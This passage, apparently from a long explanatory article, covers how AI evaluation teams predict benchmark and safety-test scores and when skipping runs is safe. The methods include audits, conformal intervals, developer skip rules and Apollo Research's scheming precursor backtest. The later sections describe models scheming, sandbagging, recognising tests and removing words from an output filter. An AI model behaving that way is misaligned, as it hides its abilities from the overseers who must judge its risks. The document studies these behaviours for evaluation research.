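A predictor trained before July would have had six ARC-AGI-3 scores, all between 0.10% and 0.50%. Such small differences are almost useless for comparing ability. Opus 4.7 scored 0.32 percentage points lower than the older Opus 4.6, a gap it could have closed by completing two more levels of a single game. Early scores on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, were also low and close together. Models that solved between 17% and 56% of ARC-AGI-1 all scored between 0.9% and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper *ARC-AGI-2* advises against treating scores below 5% as meaningful.

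Near-zero scores are also compatible with many different future scores. Suppose a model's score depends on its general ability *θ* through the S-curve from item response theory, σ(*a* × (*θ* − *b*)), and that current models have an ability of about 0 and a future model will have an ability of 3.

| Possible curve | *a* | *b* | Score at ability 0 | Score at ability 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
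| Steep | 3 | 2 | 0.25% | 95% |
| Gradual | 1 | 6 | 0.25% | 5% |

Both curves fit the records, so the team can't tell from the records whether to expect 5% or 95%. The small differences in ability between current models could in principle show which curve is right, but the models' scores are too noisy.

A predictor may nevertheless produce a confident answer. If it standardised the four launch scores in the way BenchPress does, it would predict about 1.7% for a model three standard deviations above the average. Opus 5 turned out to be about eight standard deviations above. (BenchPress itself would have made no prediction, because it excludes benchmarks with fewer than eight scores.)

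The obvious probe benchmarks would not have given much warning either. At its highest setting, Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize describes as competitive with earlier leaders. Scores on these probes were already near the maximum when scores on the target benchmark were still near the minimum.

A partial run would have been more useful. The run in which Astra scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $4,700 for every ten games. If a model completes 30% of the games and makes no progress in the others, a random sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one that it completes. One completed game is enough to show that the old scores no longer predict performance, and the team can then decide whether to pay for the remaining games.

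### The same model with a score of 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. Astra's best score rose from 62.7% with the Standard harness to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and the higher-scoring run cost less, at $18,817.

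OpenAI had asked for features like these in July. It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. With both settings changed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes results from both harnesses.

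The harness also changes how other settings affect the score. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. In the Provider Adapter, all six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. A predictor that learned the effect of reasoning effort in one harness would mispredict it in the other.

A better harness helps more on some games than on others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

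If a record omits the harness, the predictor will attribute the harness's effect to the model. After Astra's release, news coverage widely compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch report compared the 99.9% with the 7.8%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* contains results from both harnesses, so anyone who copies its scores into a matrix has to record the harness for each one.

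### Which decisions survive

Decisions are most reliable when they use fresh results from the new system, even if the team runs only part of the benchmark. They are less reliable when they depend on how scores were related before the change.

| What has changed | Usually still sound | No longer safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is stronger than any on record | Estimating its score from a random sample of items | Using a regression fitted to weaker models, or comparing top models only on medium-difficulty tasks |
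| The training method is new | Estimating its score from a random sample of items | Predicting its score from other benchmarks before similar models are on record |
| The scaffold is new | Ranking complete agents on part of the benchmark | Reusing a ranking of models from another scaffold |
| The benchmark is new and all scores are near zero | Running a few random tasks to see whether a model makes progress | Skipping a new model because earlier ones failed |
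| The benchmark has been revised | Comparing results on items that did not change | Combining old and new total scores |

A team that still wants to skip a run after such a change should at least assume larger errors. For the company with a predicted score of 41 and a threshold of 50, tripling the typical error would raise the estimated chance that the model reaches the threshold from 9% to 33%. The $700 run would then be worthwhile if a miss cost more than about $2,100, instead of $7,500. The error could more than triple, as it did for the regression on random items, which had an error of 2.9 points on similar models and 13.6 points on stronger ones.

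## Checking a predictor once it has begun to skip runs

A team can count false skips among past models only if it ran the benchmark on all of them. Once a predictor begins to skip runs, the team no longer gets the scores it needs to count new false skips. If the team skips a model that would have scored 55, it never sees that score, and the mistake looks the same in its records as a correct skip.

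Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. The paper's solution uses the records of lenient judges, which include outcomes for people whom strict judges would have jailed. An evaluation team could similarly use results from a laboratory that still runs every evaluation, if both run them with the same settings.

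### How retraining makes the error worse

Suppose a team predicts scores on a programming benchmark from a cheap general-knowledge quiz. A third of the models score 30 on the quiz, a third 50 and a third 70. Half the models with a quiz score of 30 get 18 on the benchmark. The other half are programming specialists and get 54, so the group's average is 36.

In the first year, the team runs the benchmark on every model and fits a straight line to the results. In the second year, it skips every run with a predicted score below 35. It then refits the line using only the second year's results, because older models are a poor guide to new ones.

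| Quiz score | True average on the benchmark | First prediction | Prediction after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 36 | 33 | 18 |
| 50 | 39 | 45 | 39 |
| 70 | 60 | 57 | 60 |

The first line was three points too low for the bottom group, which was enough to make the team skip those models. The new line, fitted without their results, is 18 points too low for the same group. If the team would adopt any model that scores at least 50, half of these skips are false. Yet the predictor seems to have improved, because its line now passes exactly through the averages of the two groups the team still measures.

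*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained only on records of observed cases can only extrapolate to the unobserved ones. More records of the same kind need not help, as *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves for decisions such as loans. If a fixed cutoff wrongly rejects a group of good borrowers, the rule that performs best on the resulting records may reject them too.

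A similar loop can distort how a team divides its budget. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models an officer who visits one of two areas each day, choosing each with probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. An evaluation team could make the same mistake by giving most of its runs to the kind of model that has produced the most surprises.

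### Auditing a random share of the skips

The remedy is to carry out some of the skippable runs anyway, chosen at random. These are audit runs, and they work as follows:

1. The predictor marks a run as skippable.
2. The team assigns it an audit probability *π*, using only recorded information, and draws a random number to decide whether to run it.
3. The team stores *π*, the prediction and the version of the predictor, whatever the draw decides.
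4. If the draw selects the run, the team carries it out in full and records whether skipping it would have been a false skip, or miss.
5. When the team estimates the miss rate, it gives each audited result a weight of 1/*π*.

The estimate is

miss rate = (1/*N*) × sum over audited runs of *m*/*π*

where *N* is the number of skippable runs and *m* is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The weights are the same as those Angelopoulos and colleagues use for single test items. In this invented example, the team audits more of the runs with predictions close to its cutoff of 35.

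| Predicted score | Skippable runs | *π* | Audits | Misses found | Estimated misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 to 35 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 4 | 8 |
| Below 30 | 300 | 0.1 | 30 | 1 | 10 |

The estimated miss rate is 18/400, or 4.5%. Dividing the five misses by the 80 audits would have given a higher figure, 6.3%, because the team audited riskier runs more often. The standard error is about 2.5 points, mostly because one miss counts as ten. The team therefore can't yet tell whether the rate is below 3.5%, the break-even rate for skipping a $700 run when a miss loses $20,000.

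The same weights also correct the training data. If the team in the quiz example audits a tenth of the bottom group and counts each result ten times, the prediction for that group returns, on average, to 33. It doesn't reach 36 because a straight line can't fit all three averages. But the team also learns from the audits that half of the group scores above 50, which is enough reason to stop skipping it.

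As with test items, every case needs some chance of selection, so the team has to include even its most expensive benchmark in the audits. De-Arteaga and colleagues also discuss this condition. Engineers shouldn't choose audits by intuition. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that analysts can't adjust for unrecorded information that affects both the choice of cases and their outcomes.

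### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the team audits *n* skippable runs, all with the same probability, and finds no misses. If the true miss rate is *p* and the audits are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

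If 300 audits find no misses, the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. A single miss among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 2 in 100,000, the team would need about 150,000 audits with no misses.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to clean audits on a noisy benchmark. If an audit run detects a miss only 80% of the time, an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate requires 375 clean audits instead of 300.

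At $700 per run, 300 audits cost $210,000. A team that audits a tenth of its skippable runs would need 3,000 skippable runs to reach 300 audits. There are also too few models for the stricter limit. The BenchPress matrix has 84, and the *Every Eval Ever* repository has 22,235, about a seventh of the 150,000 needed.

Many of these models are also closely related, so their results are not independent. If the 300 audited models are 30 models in ten almost identical versions each, the team has about 30 independent audits, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%. The limit also applies to the audited mix as a whole, not to each type of model within it. If only 50 of the 300 models are programming specialists, the limit for them is 6%.

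Audits are much cheaper when the predictor stops single attempts, as EarlyEval does. The team can let a random sample of the attempts the predictor would have stopped run to the end. A whole attempt on SWE-bench Verified costs less than $2, so 300 audits cost less than $600. But attempts by the same agent are alike, so even if the audits find no errors for today's agents, the predictor may be wrong about the next one.

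### A backtest that resembles real use

Before letting a predictor skip runs, the team can test it on past releases, making each decision with only the information available at the time. Gibbs and Candès ran such a test on stock-market volatility in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). For each trading day, they fitted a model to the previous 1,250 days and predicted an interval for that day's volatility. They then plotted how often the intervals contained the true value over a moving two-year window. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the plot showed that intervals with a fixed setting failed during the 2008 financial crisis, a failure that a single average over all years could have hidden.

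For AI evaluations, the cutoff should be based on a score's publication date, not the model's release date. Because one model's results can reveal those of closely related models, the team should also hold out whole groups, chosen to match the decisions it expects to make.

| What the team holds out | Decision this imitates |
| --- | --- |
| Every version of a model family | Whether to test a new developer's first model |
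| Every run in one scaffold | Whether to test agents again after a change of scaffold |
| All but the first few results on one benchmark | Whether to rely on predictions for a new benchmark |

Several of these changes can happen at once. Shi and colleagues held out models and scaffolds in separate tests of EarlyEval, so their results don't show how well it would work for a new model in a new scaffold.

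The team should choose its skipping threshold using the oldest releases, write it down, and then count misses on the later ones. It should report these misses as well as the average error. Suppose a backtest covers 40 releases, eight of which scored 50 or more, and the predictor would have skipped 22 releases, including two of those eight. The median error might be only four points, but 9% of the skips would be wrong (95% interval about 1% to 29%), and the predictor would miss a quarter of the models the team wanted to find.

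A backtest also has a selective labels problem if an earlier predictor or a tight budget has left gaps in the records. Suppose the new predictor would skip 400 past runs, but only 300 of them have results, including six misses. The miss rate could be anywhere from 1.5%, if none of the other 100 is a miss, to 26.5%, if all of them are. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which analysts can narrow such a range to a single estimate. First, among runs with the same recorded features, whether a run has a result must be unrelated to what the result would be. Second, every kind of run must have had some chance of being measured. Random audits meet both conditions by design.

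### Conformal intervals when the data change

Ordinary conformal intervals assume that a new case comes from the same source as the past ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, relax this assumption for changes in the mix of cases. They give each past error a weight:

*w* = frequency of such cases now / frequency of such cases in the past

Suppose 80 of 100 past models were generalists and 20 were programming specialists, but half of the new models are specialists. Each generalist's error gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each specialist's error gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 90% interval extends to the error that has 90% of the total weight at or below it. Uneven weights make the interval less certain, as if the team had fewer records. The effective number of records is (sum of *w*)²/(sum of *w*²), which is 64 here instead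 of 100.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. When they changed the mix of cases, ordinary 90% intervals contained 82.2% of the true values. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the correct ratios and 91.0% with estimated ratios.

The method makes three assumptions that often fail for AI evaluations:

- The relation between features and results must stay the same. A new scaffold or a revised benchmark changes it.
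- Every kind of new case must also occur among the past ones. A model stronger than any on record has no past equivalent. If such models are merely rare in the records, the method errs on the safe side. When the new case's own weight exceeds 10% of the total, the 90% interval includes every possible score, so the team runs the benchmark.
- The team must know the weights or estimate them well. The researchers trained a classifier to tell past cases from about 190 new ones, whereas an evaluation team may have a single new model.

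Gibbs and Candès make no assumption about how the data change. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the intervals after each result:

*α*(next) = *α*(now) + *γ* × (target − error)

Here *α* is the miss rate used to calculate the next interval, and the error is 1 if the last interval missed the true score and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and their step size *γ* of 0.005, a miss lowers *α* by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval. A hit raises *α* by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

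After *T* predictions, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most 181/*T* at these settings. With only 100 predictions, this limit is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. It takes 3,620 predictions to guarantee a difference of at most five percentage points. A step ten times larger reduces that to 380, but the intervals then change abruptly after each miss. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so the intervals could be wrong for every major release if they are right for all the minor updates.

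A more basic problem is that the method needs the true result after every prediction, and a skipped run provides none. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the method to cases where only some results are observed. The usual correction is to divide each adjustment by the probability of seeing the result, as *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes for a related method. With a 10% audit rate, one observed miss would lower *α* from 10% to 5.5%, and a second in a row would lower it to 1%.

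*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting even closer to skipping, in which a system either predicts a case or checks it, but never both. For *T* cases, the method checks a random share of *T*^(−1/3), which is 10% when there are 1,000 cases. Each check shows how well every candidate interval width would have done, and the method then favours the widths with the best weighted record. The paper also proves that choosing the checks more cleverly can't improve the worst-case guarantee.

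That guarantee is weak for small numbers of decisions. With eleven candidate widths and the method's coverage setting at 90%, the bound implies that, on average, at least 49% of 1,000 cases will get an interval that contains the true result. Ten of the 41 percentage points between 90% and 49% are lost because the bound counts checked cases as failures. Raising the guarantee to 86% would take a million decisions, far more than any team makes about whole benchmarks.

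## Whether cheap results can stand in for safety evaluations

Safety evaluations have even fewer past cases for checking a predictor than ordinary benchmarks do, yet developers already skip some of them based on results from quicker checks. They decide using rules much simpler than the predictors described so far. A developer runs a few quick benchmarks or adds up a model's training compute, then runs the more demanding tests only if the result is above a set limit.

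*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes three approaches that differ considerably in time and expense. A relative capability assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe, and takes a few days. A bottleneck assessment tests a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think limits attackers' ability to cause serious harm, and can take a couple of weeks. In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless version of an attack's main steps, some with the model's help and some without, which is too expensive to repeat for every model. Under a typical skip rule, the benchmark comparison determines whether the other two are needed.

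### Rules with a number in them

Anthropic had an explicit skip rule until February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had gone through one. Either of two conditions was enough:

- On automated tests in risk-relevant areas, the model showed at least four times the effective compute of that earlier model.
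- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods for getting more out of a model had accumulated.

A company official could also order an assessment. Otherwise, in the policy's words, "no further testing is necessary".

Effective compute measures a gain in performance by the extra training compute that would have produced it. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, effective compute has increased fourfold, even if the gain came from better algorithms.

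The choice of comparison model matters as much as the fourfold threshold. Suppose a developer fully tests a model and then releases four updates, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The updates have 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 times the effective compute of the tested model, so the fourth triggers an assessment. If the developer compared each update only with its predecessor, the ratio would always be 1.5 and no update would trigger an assessment.

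The six-month limit covers improvements that the benchmark comparison could miss, such as better prompts and scaffolds for an unchanged model. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure the effect of these improvements. The limit was originally three months. According to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), the company extended it to avoid rushed work after finishing one round of tests three days late. It also found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for, which covered a sixfold increase in scale. The company could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques, so it relied on rough predictions.

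Version 2.2 also let an easier test stand in for a harder one. One of its danger thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would rule this out if a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This is reasonable because a model that can't do these tasks can't replace a researcher, but it works only while models fail the easier test. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the researcher threshold, but added that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like.

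The rewrite that month removed the numbers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy does not define "significantly", so outsiders can't check this standard against reported figures as they could have checked a fourfold limit. These triggers govern when Anthropic publishes an analysis, not which tests it runs.

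### Rules for models behind the frontier

METR has written a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a developer can rely on low-cost tests as long as all three of these conditions hold:

- The model scores below a set limit on every listed benchmark of general ability, such as MMLU. The limits are meant to be conservatively below the best scores of early 2024.
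- It scores below a set limit on every listed benchmark of a dangerous field, such as questions about laboratory protocols.
- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the developer must fully evaluate the model. It must then repeat the full evaluation for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. METR's template leaves the limits blank for each developer to fill in, but lists reference scores beside them. On the laboratory-protocol questions, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. METR advises setting the limit significantly below such scores.

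Requiring a low score on every benchmark gives some protection against a single misleading result, but less than one might expect from the number of benchmarks, because one cause can lower all the scores together. For example, if a developer runs its model in a poor scaffold, the model may score below the limit on every agent benchmark. METR therefore asks developers who use agent benchmarks to try several scaffolds and to read the transcripts for simple failures.

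The Frontier Model Forum describes similar practices among its members. Some skip the assessments for models trained with less than a set amount of compute, unless a model has specialised abilities, for instance because it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers typically also skip them for models they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad measures, such as GPQA and real-world tasks. The report treats this early screening as sufficient evidence of lower risk. It gives no figure for either limit, so two companies could follow it and test very different sets of models.

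OpenAI combines frequent automated tests with rarer expert studies. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an automated test can have an indicator threshold, and a score above it suggests that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, automated tests have to keep pace with models that now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Experts still carry out "deep dives", which a commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes as more rigorous but less frequent. The details may change, since OpenAI began another rewrite in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

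The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework rely on early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold. The threshold should be low enough to give a warning before a model could reach a critical capability level between rounds of tests. In the first version, from 2024, the company aimed to run a new round after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

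The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has a rule based on comparison. A signatory normally has to let independent outside experts evaluate a model that could pose systemic risks. It can skip this for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would increase the risk. (OpenAI's public summary of its own procedures under the code is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.)

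All these rules assume that a model with low scores on the cheap measure is unlikely to be dangerous. A backtest can check that assumption if someone has also run the expensive tests on the low-scoring models.

### How Apollo Research tested its own warning signs

A precursor evaluation tests for a skill that a model would need to do something dangerous. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) backtests such evaluations for scheming, in which a model works covertly towards goals that conflict with those of its developers or users.

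In May 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, built two kinds of precursor test. The first requires a model to reason about itself. In one task, the model has to write an email containing a word that a filter blocks, so it must detect that something is changing its output and remove the word from the filter's list. The second requires a model to keep track of what someone else knows. In one task, the model has to order supplies for a gender reveal party based on a doctor's email, without revealing the baby's sex to the parent it is working for.

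In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself. The model receives a goal and then comes across evidence that its developers or users want something else, and the testers record whether it responds with deception or subversion. Every test in both sets has an easy, a medium and a hard version, which differ in how many hints the model receives.

For the backtest, Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each evaluation and recorded how often each succeeded. With 100 runs, the standard error of a success rate is at most five percentage points, so chance variation between runs can't explain large disagreements between the two sets.

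The researchers first compared both sets of scores with a general intelligence score from Artificial Analysis. Precursor scores had a correlation of 0.816 with general capability. Scheming scores had a correlation of 0.412, which narrowly missed statistical significance, since with 22 models a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval around 0.412 runs from about zero to 0.7, so the data are compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one.

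The precursors' high correlation with general capability suggests that they measured much the same thing as an ordinary benchmark. If general capability were the only link between precursor and scheming scores, the expected correlation between them would be 0.816 × 0.412, or about 0.34, and the precursors would explain only about 11% of the variance in scheming. Apollo did find low *R*² values when it predicted the scheming scores directly.

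### Why the warnings failed

A skip rule needs two thresholds, one for the precursor score that triggers the scheming test and one for the scheming score that counts as dangerous. Suppose they are 0.3 and 0.1. A model that scores 0.2 on the precursors and would score 0.4 on scheming is a miss, because the developer never runs the scheming test. A model that scores 0.5 on the precursors and zero on scheming is a false alarm, and the only harm is an unnecessary test.

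Apollo Research tried ten values for each threshold, or 100 pairs, at each level of difficulty. Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the danger threshold was so high, such as a scheming score of 0.85, that hardly any models counted as dangerous. Many of the pairs in which the alarm threshold was at least as high as the danger threshold did produce misses. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more dangerous models but also set off more false alarms, and sending nearly every model to the full test would save almost no evaluation runs.

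The hard precursors were the worst stand-ins. Apollo had expected models to score higher on precursors than on scheming, since the necessary skills should appear before the behaviour. This mostly held for the easy and medium versions, but not for the hard ones. Without a hint, the email task requires the model to suspect that something has altered its output, which almost never happens in normal use. Even very capable models often failed to check and scored zero. They had missed one insight, but a skip rule would have treated their zeros as a lack of the general skill.

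The difficulty levels showed signs of this problem before any predictions were made. Between the easy and medium versions, 75.9% of the precursor tasks became harder, as intended, and 8.3% became easier. For the scheming tasks, the figures were 55.3% and 7.9%. Ties were much more common between the medium and hard versions because so many models scored zero. Like the early scores on ARC-AGI-3, these zeros are of little use for comparing models.

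The easy precursors predicted the easy scheming tests better than the medium and hard versions predicted each other. Hints in the easy versions may be part of the reason. In the easy version of one scheming test, the instructions tell the model to check whether its goals match its developers' and suggest how to respond if they don't, so the result depends largely on whether the model can carry out the suggestion. In the hard version, the model has to come up with the idea itself, so the result also depends on what it is inclined to do.

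Apollo judged the overall predictive power of the precursor evaluations to be low to medium. It found the easy versions somewhat useful and the hard ones neutral or actively misleading, and concluded that the evaluations were clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions. It advises evaluators to build precursors only when they can't test for the dangerous ability directly.

Apollo presents the result as a research note, less rigorous than a paper and based on a small set of tests. It also admits that the scheming tests mix ability with inclination, so they may be a poor standard for judging a test of ability alone. Better precursors might predict better, especially since a designer could fix the main flaw in the hard versions. But the backtest had the benefit of hindsight. Nobody could have known in May 2024 that the easy versions would be the useful ones, so a real skip rule would probably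 have done worse.

### Dangerous abilities and dangerous tendencies

The gap between Apollo's two correlations fits a broader distinction between capabilities, which are things a model can do when it tries, and propensities, which are things it tends to do. Many dangerous capabilities draw on the same knowledge and reasoning as harmless ones. A model that is good at finding errors in software will probably be good at finding security flaws, so its programming scores provide some warning. A propensity such as deception depends more on how the developer trained the model, and two models with identical programming scores may differ widely in honesty.

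*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks correlate with their general capability. The researchers summarised capability with the first principal component of the models' scores on standard benchmarks, much as Pimpale and colleagues did with PC-1. Scores on some tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge rose strongly with capability. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models did worse because they knew more that could be misused. Scores on tests of social bias were much less related to capability.

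Ren and colleagues were worried that companies would present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. Their finding also implies that a predictor can most easily replace the safety benchmarks that add least to what the developer already knows, because those benchmarks closely follow capability. Tests of tendencies that are independent of capability add the most and are the hardest to predict.

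The models in that study are now old, but there is a similar hint in the 2026 BenchPress matrix, where the suite of safety tests was the hardest benchmark to match with another. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one suite.

Apollo's figures show how much the difference matters for prediction. If a cheap score has a correlation *r* with the result of a safety test, a straight-line prediction has a typical error of

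√(1 − *r*²) × the spread of the true results

With *r* = 0.816, the prediction error is 58% of the spread in scores, so the cheap score removes 42% of the uncertainty. With *r* = 0.412, it removes only 9%. A developer who predicted scheming from general capability would do only slightly better than by assuming every model was average.

A rule based only on capability also misses changes in a model's tendencies. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to be more persistent, and the new version is also more willing to deceive users to finish a task. Its benchmark scores are unchanged, so its effective compute has not increased and a fourfold limit would not trigger any tests. A six-month limit might eventually trigger them, but perhaps only after months of use. The European code partly covers this case, since a known difference in tendencies disqualifies a model from the exemption, but the developer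 would probably learn about the difference only from a test.

A model's specific capabilities can also differ from what its general scores suggest. The Frontier Model Forum advises that a model with below-frontier general scores may still need a thorough assessment if, for example, a new type of input or output makes it more useful in a biology laboratory. By contrast, a longer memory for text may be commercially valuable without giving an attacker anything new. Experts have to judge which kind of change has occurred, because the predictor's records contain no models with the new feature.

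### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Some dangerous behaviours are so rare that even the full test will probably not reveal them. A developer may test a model on 1,000 questions and then release it to users who ask millions. If all 1,000 answers are safe, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or 3,000 failures per million questions.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from such a test. The researchers estimate each question's "elicitation probability", the probability that it would produce the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether each answer was safe. They can ask the same question many times or, if the behaviour is a specific answer, calculate the probability the model assigns to the words in that answer.

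Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones follow a pattern. The researchers transform each probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

and find that, among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share of questions with a score above *ψ* falls roughly in a straight line as *ψ* rises. They fit the line to the highest scores in the test and extend it to a much larger number of questions. The theory of extreme values, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, gives reasons to expect such a line.

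Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 questions, the tenth-riskiest question (one in 100) has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵ and the riskiest (one in 1,000) has a probability of 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. A straight line in *ψ* means that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Number of questions | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest question |
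| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 (tested) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.08 | 8% |
| 1 million | 0.65 | 22% |

Asking each of the 1,000 test questions once would give only about a 0.2% chance of seeing the behaviour. But among a million similar questions, at least one is forecast to produce it more than a fifth of the times it is asked.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of questions. The behaviours they predicted included helping users with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power. Like other extrapolations, the method requires later questions to come from the same source as the test questions. People who deliberately search for a harmful answer will find risky questions much faster than ordinary users. The effect of a small error in the slope also grows with each tenfold increase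 in the number of questions. If each increase multiplied the exponent by 0.7 instead of 0.6, the probability for a million questions would be 9% instead of 22%.

The method also doesn't let a developer skip the test. It uses a small test to estimate what a much larger one would find, and it requires more work on each question than recording a pass or fail. In the example, it would give the developer a reason to investigate further even though the test found no failures.

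### When the model affects its own score

The predictors so far rely on the assumption that a low score means low ability. A model may also score low because it refuses to answer or because it deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework lists sandbagging among its research categories.

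Underperformance is a problem for any evaluation, but a skip rule makes it worse. When a model underperforms on one expensive test, other tests may still reveal its ability, but if it underperforms on the cheap test used to decide whether to run the others, the developer skips them. The developer also records a score that is too low and then uses it as data for predictions about later models.

Refusals are the easiest case to correct. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing versions of a model with reduced safety restrictions, because a normal version may refuse questions it could answer well. Attackers can sometimes get around the restrictions, so a refusal doesn't show that they can't use the ability.

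A predictor can help to detect deliberate underperformance if the developer also looks for scores well below the prediction. Suppose a model's results in chemistry, programming and laboratory planning predict a score of 62% on a test of hazardous biology, with an interval from 48% to 76%, and the model scores 30%. This would be a reason to read the transcripts, because the model did much worse than its other abilities suggest, but under a simple skip rule the low score would count as reassuring. The Forum similarly suggests that unexpectedly low results may call for more thorough testing, since the cause may be a faulty setup or a model that is deliberately underperforming.

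Comparing a model's predicted score with its actual score fails if the model underperforms on all the tests by a similar amount, because the prediction then falls along with the score. Training compute and scheduled assessment dates don't depend on the model's answers, and the model can't reduce the compute already used or delay the next assessment. They predict test scores less accurately than probe benchmarks do, but they are harder to manipulate, so they are worth keeping as separate triggers for evaluation.

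If models behave well whenever they recognise a safety test, a predictor based on their past results will accurately forecast more good test results. The forecast will still be wrong about how the models behave with real users. Backtests and audit runs cannot detect this error, because both compare the prediction with another test score. Detecting it requires other evidence, such as monitoring the models in use.

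### Adding tests and removing them

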